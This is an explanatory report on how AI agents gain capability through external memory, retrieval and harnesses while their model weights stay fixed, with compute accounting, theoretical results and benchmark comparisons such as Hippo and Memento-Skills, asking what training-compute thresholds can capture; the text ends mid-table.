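# AI capability gained from memory and retrieval without weight updates, and what training-compute rules can register

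## How an agent can improve while its model stays fixed

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, then read the results and choose the next step. The model is expensive to train, and its developer normally leaves it unchanged after release. The agent can still improve, because its software can keep notes on finished tasks and show them to the model when a similar task comes up. A task that first took three steps may then take only one.

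Several laws and company policies use compute thresholds, which apply duties to models whose training used more than a stated amount of computation. When an agent changes through memory and retrieval, its model's training computation stays the same, which raises the question of how much of the change these rules can register.

### Weights, context, harness and external memory

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them, and ordinary use does not change them. The Transformer news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not alter any of its weights. Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed during use. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model that adjusted to every user would also adjust to hostile ones.

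Anything new therefore has to reach the model as input. The context is the text and other input that a model can read while producing a given output, such as the request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier steps. It has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Models also recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field.

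The harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and decides what goes into the context each time. External memory is information outside the weights that an agent can write, keep between tasks and read again. It can be stored in anything from a text file to a searchable database. Retrieval means selecting stored items and placing them in the context, which is the only way the model can access them.

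There is disagreement about whether this counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include any lasting change outside the weights that affects later behaviour. According to the paper, knowledge in the weights is hard to write but gives the most stable recall, while external memory is easy to write but depends on retrieval at every use. For oversight, the choice of word matters less than whether the agent does better on later tasks.

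### One cycle of a memory agent

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience. One part of the test illustrates the mechanism with a database of Amazon product reviews that has unhelpful column names. Reviews of electronics are in a table named `g2_reviews`, and a column named `vrf` marks verified purchases. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent gets no description of any of this. It receives a question in plain English and may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers.

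Suppose an agent worked on such a database on Monday, found the table and the column after some searching, and saved a note about them. On Tuesday someone asks how many electronics purchases were verified.

The harness first searches the external memory for notes that bear on the question. A common method converts the question and each note into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the few notes whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The most similar notes are not always the most useful. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs a crash log from two sessions earlier, which may look nothing like the question. *Memento-Skills* (2026) addresses this problem for an agent that stores its experience as files of instructions and code. It trains a separate selector to favour the items most likely to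 lead to success.

The model then reads the question and Monday's note together and writes a query that counts the rows of `g2_reviews` where `vrf` equals 1. The harness runs it and returns the count, and the model answers. This took one query, while Asawa and colleagues estimate that an agent without the note would need two or three queries to rediscover the same facts.

The agent then receives feedback, which may be a grade, an error message or a correction from the user, and uses it to write to its memory. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle on a version of the same database task, but gave the writing to a second agent, the curator. The agent that answers questions can only read the memory. After it finishes, the curator receives the session record and the grade, looks up related notes, and creates, updates or deletes entries before the next question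 arrives. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

The notes vary a great deal in quality. One note in those runs warned that averaging a certain price column gives about 52.96 when the correct result is 96.23, but it didn't explain how to get the correct result. Suresh and colleagues also tried a curator that could run read-only queries, and it recorded which two tables to join, on which column and with which filters. Another note still recommended the table `attrs_g3` after a database change had removed that name, whereas the curator that could run queries recorded the current name, `product_attributes_g3`.

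Du describes the cycle with two equations, which in words come to this:

```
action(t)   = model_θ( input(t), retrieve(memory(t), input(t)), goals(t) )
memory(t+1) = write( memory(t), input(t), action(t), result(t), reward(t) )
```

Here θ stands for the weights and t counts the steps. Only memory is indexed by t, so it can change from step to step while the weights stay fixed. The same model can therefore handle the same question differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday. The two lines also depend on each other, because a false note affects the next action and the record of that action affects the next note. This is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

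An evaluator can measure how much the notes contribute by running the same system twice, once with its earlier experience available (a stateful run) and once with that experience wiped before each task (a stateless run). Asawa and colleagues call the difference in score the gain. In their database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so an answer that takes one query scores 0.93 and one that takes three scores 0.80. If Tuesday's question would have taken three queries without the note instead of one, the gain is 0.13.

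An agent can also work without a separate store. In full-context learning, the harness keeps the whole history of earlier tasks in the context. Nothing is lost until the history exceeds the context limit, but each task adds to what the model must read in later ones. Summarising the history saves room but can lose information the agent still needs. Du imagines an instruction never to call the production database that is given on the first day, survives one round of summarising and is gone by the third.

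### What a memory can hold

A store can hold facts, episodes and procedures, which let the agent do different things. "Electronics prices are in cents" is a fact. The full record of Monday's session, including its failed queries and error messages, is an episode. The steps for joining two tables and filtering the result are a procedure, and if the agent saves them as a script, it can run them later without writing them again. Du uses the psychological terms semantic, episodic and procedural memory for these. A skill library is a collection of procedures, written as instructions or as code.

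Agents derive other kinds of memory from episodes. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of processing: keeping the record as it happened, extracting a correction from a single record, and comparing many records to find a rule that holds across them. In Du's example of the third, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and an agent might infer that this user prefers the day first. Some agents do this work between tasks, reviewing their stored memories to correct, merge and delete entries. This is called consolidation, and some companies call it dreaming.

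An agent can also use documents it didn't write. If the company has a written guide to its database, the harness can fetch the relevant page just as it fetches a note, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. But the guide isn't based on the agent's experience and improves only when a person revises it. An agent that only reads documents will therefore repeat Monday's mistakes on Tuesday unless the documents happen to cover them.

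Working systems combine all of these methods. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions from about 70,000 datasets. It retrieves material from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, and has reusable instruction sets for recurring jobs such as weekly business reports. It also saves corrections. In one case, the agent did not know that filtering for a particular experiment required matching an exact string, and a saved memory supplied the rule. In screenshots of the agent working on the same question, it took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory and was still working after 22 minutes 41 seconds without it. This is a single example from the company's own post, so it can't be used to estimate an average speedup.

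### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Better results from a released model can have four quite different causes, and only one of them touches the weights.

The agent may use more computation on the current task. It could answer a query ten times and take the most common answer, or reason at greater length before answering. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling and observe that it typically leaves no lasting change once the task ends. The agent would then start the next similar task from scratch and need the same amount of computation.

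External memory persists between tasks. Hou and colleagues also test for persistence, requiring that something from the first task remain and influence the second. Search and memory can both contribute to an improvement, since an agent may find an answer through a compute-heavy search and then save it as a note that takes little compute to reuse.

Changes to the harness also last, but the agent needs no experience to benefit from them. An engineer might add a tool that lists all the tables in a database, rewrite the standing instructions or raise the limit on queries, and the agent would do better on its first question. Evaluators make such changes as part of elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give through prompts, tools and harness. The harness and memory can overlap. Hou and colleagues count memory and skills as parts of the harness, and the agent in *Memento-Skills*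 rewrites its own prompts and code. The narrower usage, in which the harness is the program and the external memory is what the program stores, usefully separates what an engineer released from what the agent accumulated afterwards.

Finally, someone may update the weights. The company could train the model further on transcripts of database sessions (fine-tuning), or use LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and adds a small set of new trainable weights to a frozen base model. Some experimental designs update weights during use. Transformer describes Google's Titans, in which a small memory module adjusts its own weights as it reads while the core model remains fixed. Abilities can also move into the weights from outside the model. Hou and colleagues discuss SKILL0, a method that first builds a skill library and then trains the skills into the model.

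### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying 3.5 by 7.1. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cautions against confusing it with FLOPS, operations per second, which is a measure of speed. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into producing a model's weights, and the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

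where the parameters are the weights, counted. The 6 comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) and many other works assume. The figure is a convention. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 and settles on 6. Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) accordingly counts active parameters. It applies the same formula to fine-tuning, so further training does add to the total.

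Using a model requires only the forward pass:

cost of use ≈ 2 × parameters, per token

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) adds a term that grows with context length, so long notes take a little more compute than the short formula implies. For a whole request, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) multiplies the compute per token by the number of tokens read plus written, counting the written tokens once for each attempt.

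Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a database question that involves 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, of which reading a 100-token note accounts for 2 × 10¹³. The curator's work uses compute at the same rate per token. All of this is inference compute, which can become large in aggregate. After three billion such questions, the model would have used as much compute for answering as for training. For this reason, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) separates the compute of one request from the compute of serving all users.

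The compute-equivalent gain of a change made after training is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement in ability. If Tuesday's agent, with its notes, did as well as an agent without notes whose model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the notes would have a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The training compute of its model would still be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

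## Theory: what an external store can add to a fixed model

The agent that answered Tuesday's database question in one query had the same weights as when it searched for the answer on Monday. Some proofs about such agents show how much a store could add to a fixed model, and others show the limits on what it can add.

### The policy changes when the memory does

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Memento-Skills* writes the policy of a memory agent as a sum over the items in its store:

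```
π(a | s, M_t) = Σ_c  μ(c | s, M_t) × p_LLM(a | s, c)
```

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, M_t is the content of the memory at step t, and c is one item in it. The retrieval rule μ gives the probability that the harness picks item c, and p_LLM gives the probability that the fixed model takes action a after reading s and c.

Suppose the store holds a correct note about the review database and an outdated one. Retrieval picks the correct note 60% of the time and the outdated one otherwise. The model writes the right query 90% of the time with the correct note and 20% of the time with the outdated one, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Deleting the outdated note raises this to 0.90, although the model responds to each note as before. If the model would succeed 70% of the time with no notes, the two-note store lowers its success rate, which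 is the danger Du sees in stale recall.

*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the cycle of retrieving, answering, scoring and writing to a stream of T tasks. The system's state at task t is the pair ⟨θ, M_t⟩, where θ is the weights and M_t is the current memory. Let R be the rule that selects notes, E the rule that extracts a lesson from each scored answer, and r_t the score on task t. The aim is to choose R and E to maximize the total score, r_1 + … + r_T. Training has the same aim but changes θ.

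If the memory counts as part of the situation, the agent becomes a standard Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Existing proofs about reinforcement learning then apply. *Memento-Skills* quotes one from an earlier paper by the same group, which shows that if rewards are bounded and later rewards count for less, a particular way of improving μ converges to the best retrieval rule. Even the best rule may give poor results if the store doesn't contain much that is useful. *MemRL* (2026), which learns a value for each stored item, proves that these values converge to the true average rewards, but only if the distribution of data stays fixed, which it does not when, for example, a company renames its tables.

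The retrieval rule can also have weights of its own. *Memento-Skills* uses a trained embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters as its selector, so "fixed weights" describes the language model, not the whole agent.

### What a harness adds to a weak model

The policy equation describes a single call to the model. A harness can make many calls and keep a record between them, and Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove that this can matter even when each call is trivial. Their proof uses complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources that a solution needs as the input grows:

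- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Looking up one entry in a table is such a problem.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input length, if it may guess at each step and one lucky series of guesses is enough.

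A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC⁰ circuits can compute anything that one pass can. Complexity theorists widely believe that some NL problems lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

Graph reachability, the standard example of a hard NL problem, is the problem of deciding whether one point can be reached from another by following one-way links. For example, six points might have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, D→E and F→E. The model only answers questions such as "Is there a link from B to D?", each of which takes one table lookup. To check whether A leads to E, the harness keeps a list of the points it has reached. In each round, it asks the model about every possible link from the newest points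 on the list, called the frontier, to points it has not reached.

| Round | Frontier | Questions asked | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | 2 | E |
| 4 | E | 1 | none |

The search ends after 14 questions. The list includes E but not F, so A leads to E but not to F. For N points, the harness needs at most N² questions, and its record takes about 3N bits.

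A model without the harness has to answer from the whole graph at once. A very simple circuit can translate any NL problem into a reachability problem, so a fixed-depth model that solved reachability for graphs of every size would put all of NL inside TC⁰, contradicting the assumption. A chain of thought (reasoning the model writes out before it answers) does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a TC⁰ circuit could then check every possible chain at the same time.

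This result is narrower than it may seem, because the harness does all of the searching and would work just as well with an ordinary lookup table in place of the model. The theorem does not cover the longer chains of thought that many current models write. The harness needs its lists only until the run ends, so the proof applies only to state within one task, not to memory between tasks.

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do what a harness does. They trained a student model on records of a teacher, a model of the same size running inside a harness, and then tested the student alone. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, the student stayed below the teacher no matter how much data it had or how long it trained. For competition mathematics, they used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, in a harness that collects several attempts and has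 the model merge them in stages. The teacher reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, while the student levelled off near 36% and the plain model solved about 31%. Fine-tuning all of the student's weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

These results suggest that a harness can make up for some lack of model size. They do not test the theorem, because the larger student also has a fixed depth and the theorem rules out fixed-depth students of every size. A harness also did not always help. With a 4-billion-parameter model built for writing proofs, four versions of the harness that made five to seven calls showed no clear gain over a single call, and only a version that made 40 calls showed one.

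### A fixed model with memory can run any algorithm

Schuurmans (2023) had already proved a broader result in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A deterministic model that reads at most 4,096 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of nested brackets is balanced. An external memory that the system can read and write removes this restriction.

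To show this, Schuurmans made Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a model with 540 billion parameters, imitate a universal Turing machine without changing the model's weights. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any algorithm if the tape starts with the right content. The one he chose has 15 states and two symbols. The external memory holds the tape and one prompt for each state. In each cycle, the harness takes the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape and sends the result to the model. For example, in state A with the symbol 0, the correct reply is to write 0, move right and switch to state B. The harness extracts these instructions from the reply by simple text matching, stores them and starts the next cycle. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts that can occur, and the model answered each one correctly.

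*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the text-matching programs weaken this result. It also argues that language models can be universal without external memory, although memory has practical benefits. Universality therefore doesn't distinguish an agent with a store from a model that just keeps generating text.

### Why computability settles little

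Universality means that for any algorithm there is some memory content that would make the system carry it out, but not that the system would do so reliably. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get dependable replies to "if, then, else" prompts. Small error rates also add up over long computations. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no error.

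Imitating a machine this way can also take a disproportionate amount of compute. Flan-U-PaLM 540B uses about 10¹² FLOP per token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, and it must process a whole prompt and generate a reply for the imitated machine to change one symbol.

Someone must also find the right content, and Schuurmans wrote his prompts by hand. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text to place before a question is NP-hard for a fixed transformer, even when the task is one question with one right answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. The proof covers the worst case, and many useful notes, such as the name of a column, are easy to find.

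Yu and colleagues also prove that no text prompt of moderate length can make the model perform some tasks. This is compatible with Schuurmans's result because his harness changes the prompt at every call, whereas they study one prompt for all the questions in a task. A memory agent can retrieve different notes for different questions, so it is less constrained than a single fixed prompt. In their analysis, a prompt much shorter than the task usually adds little, and one much longer can make the model give the same answer to every question of a given length.

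### Limits on what the agent can read and find

*Memento-Skills* also quotes an inequality that separates two sources of error:

```
shortfall ≤ 2·R_max / (1 − γ)²  ×  ( ε_LLM(r_M) + δ_M )
```

The shortfall is the largest difference in total future reward between the best possible policy and the agent's. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. δ_M is the retrieval error, and ε_LLM is the model's error, which depends on r_M. r_M measures how far a new task can lie from the nearest stored experience. As the store fills, r_M shrinks and both errors should fall.

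The inequality is more useful for identifying causes than for forecasting. Total rewards can differ by at most 2·R_max / (1 − γ) in any case, so the inequality adds information only if the two errors sum to less than 1 − γ, which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9. The paper's selector made a suitable first choice in 58% of cases, which is probably far too low to meet that condition.

Context size limits how many notes the model can read at once. According to *Memex(RL)* (2026), an agent that reads only a short summary and at most B stored items can match one that reads its full history, if the summary and items together always contain everything the best decision requires. A question about verified purchases meets this condition because one note is enough to answer it. An audit that depends on 300 separately recorded exceptions does not meet it if the harness can load only 20 of them, unless an earlier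 summary has combined them.

Retrieval by embeddings has a geometric limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many numbers d an embedding needs if, for every possible set of k items out of n, some query must retrieve exactly that set. Each set requires its own query embedding at a minimum distance from the others, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many. Hence

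d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets and m controls how clearly the chosen items must outscore the rest. With m = 0.1, retrieving any 10 notes out of 10,000 takes at least 33 dimensions, and retrieving any 1,000 takes at least 1,354. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The true requirement is higher than this minimum, but an agent that reads a handful of notes at a time seems unlikely to reach the limit soon. It also applies only to systems that represent each item by a single embedding.

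Choosing useful notes is probably the harder problem, since similarity to the question doesn't reliably predict whether a note will help. Systems can instead rank notes by past success, but Wu and colleagues point out that a new note has no record, so the harness rarely retrieves it and its usefulness goes untested. Their system sometimes deliberately tries notes whose usefulness is uncertain.

### Limits on what the model can use

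A fixed model's training limits what even a perfectly chosen note can add. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple example with coins. A predictor is trained on coins whose chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, then given a coin that must be one of two kinds, say 20% or 80% heads. The best prediction never exceeds 80%, but after a long run of heads this predictor goes higher, because in training such runs came from coins with an even higher chance of heads. No prompt can make it optimal for the new problem. More generally, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states informally that prompt tuning can teach a model a new task only if the task is not too different from those in its original training.

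Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, estimate what this might cost when a task combines familiar concepts in new ways. With k concepts there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the agent answers correctly for every pair in its store but reaches at most accuracy α on the others. To reach a target accuracy T above α, it needs at least

(T − α) / (1 − α) × k(k − 1)/2

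stored examples. With 100 concepts, α = 0.6 and T = 0.9, that comes to about 3,700 of the 4,950 pairs. With 200 concepts it is about 14,900. If a learnable rule governs the combinations, a model that updates its weights needs a number of examples that depends on the complexity of the rule and not on the number of pairs.

All of this depends on α staying below the target. A note that states the rule instead of listing examples may raise α enough to remove the disadvantage, and Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem then no longer applies. They have not compared the two approaches on a frontier model with equal compute. Their other main point, that the agent without its notes is exactly as capable as it was at release, does not depend on this assumption. An evaluator who tested only the model would therefore find no change, however much the agent had improved.

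The model's ability also limits what it can write. Wu and colleagues observe that a model which fails at every attempt has no correct solution to compare with its mistakes, so it may record a false explanation of what went wrong. In that case, their system asks a stronger model for a solution, then gives the stronger model tools, and as a last resort asks a human expert (played by another AI model in their experiments). The store can therefore acquire knowledge that the agent's model could not have produced, though the agent's model still has to understand the notes well enough to use them.

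## Experiments by the builders of memory and retrieval systems

The proofs do not show how much a store adds in practice. Most of the evidence comes from people who build memory systems, and they usually compare a model that has the system with the same model without it. Their results range from losses of several percentage points to a gain of more than 50 points.

### Retrieved text in place of parameters

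The earliest of these experiments used documents rather than a system's own experience. In 2021, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind published *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, which describes a system called RETRO. It splits its input into short passages, searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for similar ones, and processes them through layers trained for that purpose. On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. A database can therefore hold some of what a large model stores in its weights. But DeepMind trained RETRO's weights to use retrieval, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a database to an already trained model improves it.

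In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), Shao and colleagues placed retrieved passages in the context of ordinary language models and varied the size of the datastore up to 1.4 trillion tokens. Results kept improving as the datastore grew, and a small model with a large datastore beat a larger model without one on questions that mainly test knowledge.

It was less clear that retrieved documents help with reasoning. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues described CompactDS, a filtered store of web-scale text that they built and that a single machine can search in under a second, in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. With CompactDS, models with 8 to 70 billion parameters improved by 10% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and by 33% on its harder successor, MMLU Pro. They improved by 14% on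 GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and by 19% on the MATH benchmark. These gains are relative, so a 10% improvement on a score of 60 is six points.

Documents probably help most with subjects that were scarce in the model's training data. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Experience to Expertise*, asked models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip, for Huawei's Ascend processors, for which little public code exists. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, produced working kernels for 42.0% of 88 operations when it could only revise its own attempts. With retrieval from a fixed store of programming knowledge, it reached 59.1%. When it could also add its own experience to the store, through a system called SAGE, it reached 95.5%. Half of the eight authors work at Huawei, but the test of each kernel was whether it compiled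 and ran correctly on the chip.

### Stored experience, from Voyager to ArcMemo

In 2023, Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using GPT-4. It writes small programs, saves the ones that work in a skill library, and retrieves them later by their descriptions. It found 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier agents, and its progress levelled off when its builders removed the library. Reflexion, from the same year, writes a note about a failed attempt and tries the same task again. ExpeL compares successes and failures across many training tasks and applies the resulting advice to new ones, which makes it a closer precursor of current systems than Reflexion.

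Two systems from 2025 became standard points of comparison. ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues, draws short lessons from both successes and failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the ReasoningBank paper reported gains of 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points with three different models over an agent without memory. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a growing list of advice and updates it through small edits. The ACE paper reported average gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks. Other groups have since tested ACE and similar systems on benchmarks that present tasks in sequence.

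Zhang and colleagues chose small edits because they had seen a failure in an older design, which asks the model to rewrite its whole memory after each task. In one run, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

*ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) reported a more modest result on 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Its memory, ArcMemo, stores general ideas such as "sort objects" separately, so that the model can combine them in new ways. ArcMemo raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 55.2 to 59.3, with credit for a correct answer in either of two attempts. This gain of 4.1 points is not much larger than the baseline's standard deviation across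 runs, which was 3.2 points. With the entire memory in the context instead of a selection, the score fell back to 55.2.

Ho and colleagues filled this memory from 160 solutions written by people, so it also did not come from the agent's own experience. In a separate test of learning during the evaluation, they used a simpler format and added new entries to the memory after every ten puzzles. The additions made no clear difference at first (56.0 with them and 56.7 without). After two rounds of retries, the score was 70.0 with the additions and 67.7 without, again with standard deviations of about two points.

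The same memory design can have quite different effects in different agent frameworks. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted eight older memory designs to a common interface and compared them with an empty memory and with their own system. In one framework, an adapted version of Voyager's library raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, from 43.3% to 53.0%. In another, it raised the same model's score from 31.3% to 59.7%. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and other tools, the library lowered the score in the first framework from 20.6% to 16.4%, and seven of the eight older designs did worse there than the empty memory. Their own system, which learns when to consult the memory and how much to retrieve, averaged 42.6% over six benchmarks, against 35.4% for the empty memory.

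### How Hippo writes a lesson

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, start from the problem that one attempt at a task is poor evidence. A good plan may fail through careless execution, and a bad one may succeed by luck. Their system, Hippo, therefore makes eight attempts at each task and compares them. One fixed model does all the work, in five steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The harness finds the five stored entries most similar to the task. The model picks the one that applies, or none. All eight attempts receive the same entry.
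2. **Attempt.** Eight copies of the agent work on the task in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment.
3. **Judge.** The model labels each attempt as a genuine success, a lucky success or a failure. For every attempt that is not a genuine success, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. **Compare.** If all eight attempts were genuine successes, the memory stays as it is. If most were, the errors of the rest become warnings. If only a few were, the model looks for what they did differently, and if none were, it summarises the failures.
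5. **Consolidate.** The model checks the new lesson against related entries. It discards duplicates, adds conditions that state when a lesson applies, and deletes entries that the new lesson replaces. All other entries keep their exact wording.

One of the WebArena tasks was to create a private project named "planner" on a code-hosting site and add two people to it. Only one of the eight attempts succeeded. In others, the agent followed an "Invite team members" link that leads to a help page. The new lesson warned about the link and explained how to send the invitation and check that each person appears on the member list. Hippo retrieved it for the next four tasks of the same kind and succeeded in all eight attempts at each. Without memory, the agent had failed every attempt at all four.

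Song and colleagues tested Hippo with four models on WebArena and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The scores are percentages, averaged over eight attempts per task. The table also shows their WebArena re-runs of two older systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores recurring routines.

| Fixed model | SWE-bench, no memory | SWE-bench, Hippo | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, AWM | WebArena, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Hippo |
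|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 81.6 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.8 | 76.5 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 43.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.6 | 70.7 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 42.5 |

Hippo gained between 7.0 and 8.7 points in every case. The agent attempted each task using a memory built only from earlier tasks, so it had not practised on the tasks it was scored on.

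ReasoningBank raised WebArena scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points in these experiments, while its builders had reported gains of 4.6 to 8.3 points. The models and harness were different, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that gains measured by a system's builders may not carry over to other settings. Hippo's own results have not yet been tested in the same way.

### When accumulation stops helping

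The most important of Hippo's experiments followed memory over a longer period. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro. At intervals they paused the learning and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks, which it had already worked on, and on 50 tasks it never saw during learning.

AWM and ReasoningBank raised the model's scores at first, but as their memories grew, the scores declined and eventually fell below those of the same model without memory. This happened on both the early and the unseen tasks, and sooner on the unseen ones. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, while the better of the two older systems solved 62% and 60%. Hippo had kept 83 memory entries, AWM 270 and ReasoningBank 665.

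Song and colleagues offer two explanations, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. New entries may compete with older, better ones for the few places in the context, so a useful lesson stays in the store but never reaches the model. The model may also misjudge its own work and save a false lesson, which retrieval then keeps bringing back.

Hippo differs from the older systems in more than consolidation, so comparing it with them can't establish that accumulation does the damage and consolidation prevents it. A cleaner comparison is with a version of Hippo that adds entries but never deletes any. After 400 tasks, that version solved 72% of the early tasks and 66% of the unseen ones. Deletion thus appears to add 14 to 16 points, or seven to eight tasks out of 50, though this was measured with the tasks in only one order. The version without deletion was still well ahead of AWM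 and ReasoningBank, so the way a system writes its lessons must matter as well.

A second experiment, on WebArena with the same model, varied the writing and the storage separately. The score without memory was 64.2%.

| How the system wrote lessons | How it stored them | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A separate summary of each attempt | Added only | 61.3% |
| A comparison of the eight attempts | Added only | 70.1% |
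| A comparison of the eight attempts | Rewrote old entries freely | 54.6% |
| A comparison of the eight attempts | Added and deleted, no rewriting | 72.9% |

Accumulating good lessons scored almost six points higher than having no memory, and accumulating poor ones scored about three points lower. The worst result came from letting the model edit and merge old entries as it liked, which is a form of consolidation. This resembles the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw before they built ACE. The model can lose a detail or introduce an error each time it rewrites an entry, whereas Hippo keeps an entry's wording unchanged until it deletes the entry.

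Wu and colleagues found a milder effect when they tested their system, U-Mem, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The model scored 37.8% without memory, 49.2% with a version of U-Mem that only added entries, and 52.4% with the full system. Only adding entries therefore doesn't always make a model perform worse than it would without memory. The result may depend on how many of the stored lessons are wrong, and U-Mem checks its answers to the training questions against the correct ones.

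Experience can make an agent worse, and its ability may rise at some points and fall at others. A test after 50 tasks might overstate what the agent can do after 400 tasks with one memory system and understate it with another.

### Memento-Skills and tasks the agent has not seen

For each question, the trained selector in *Memento-Skills* picks a skill, or the model writes a new one if nothing fits. The model follows the skill, and a judge compares the result with the reference answer. After a failure, the model identifies the skill most responsible and edits its files. If that skill has failed too often, the model writes a replacement instead. The system then tests the changed skill, undoes the change if the test fails, and tries the question again.

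*Memento-Skills* reports results for Gemini 3.1 Flash on questions held back from training:

| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Skills before and after | Test score, skills fixed | Test score, skills improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100 | 65 | 5 → 41 | 52.3% | 66.0% |
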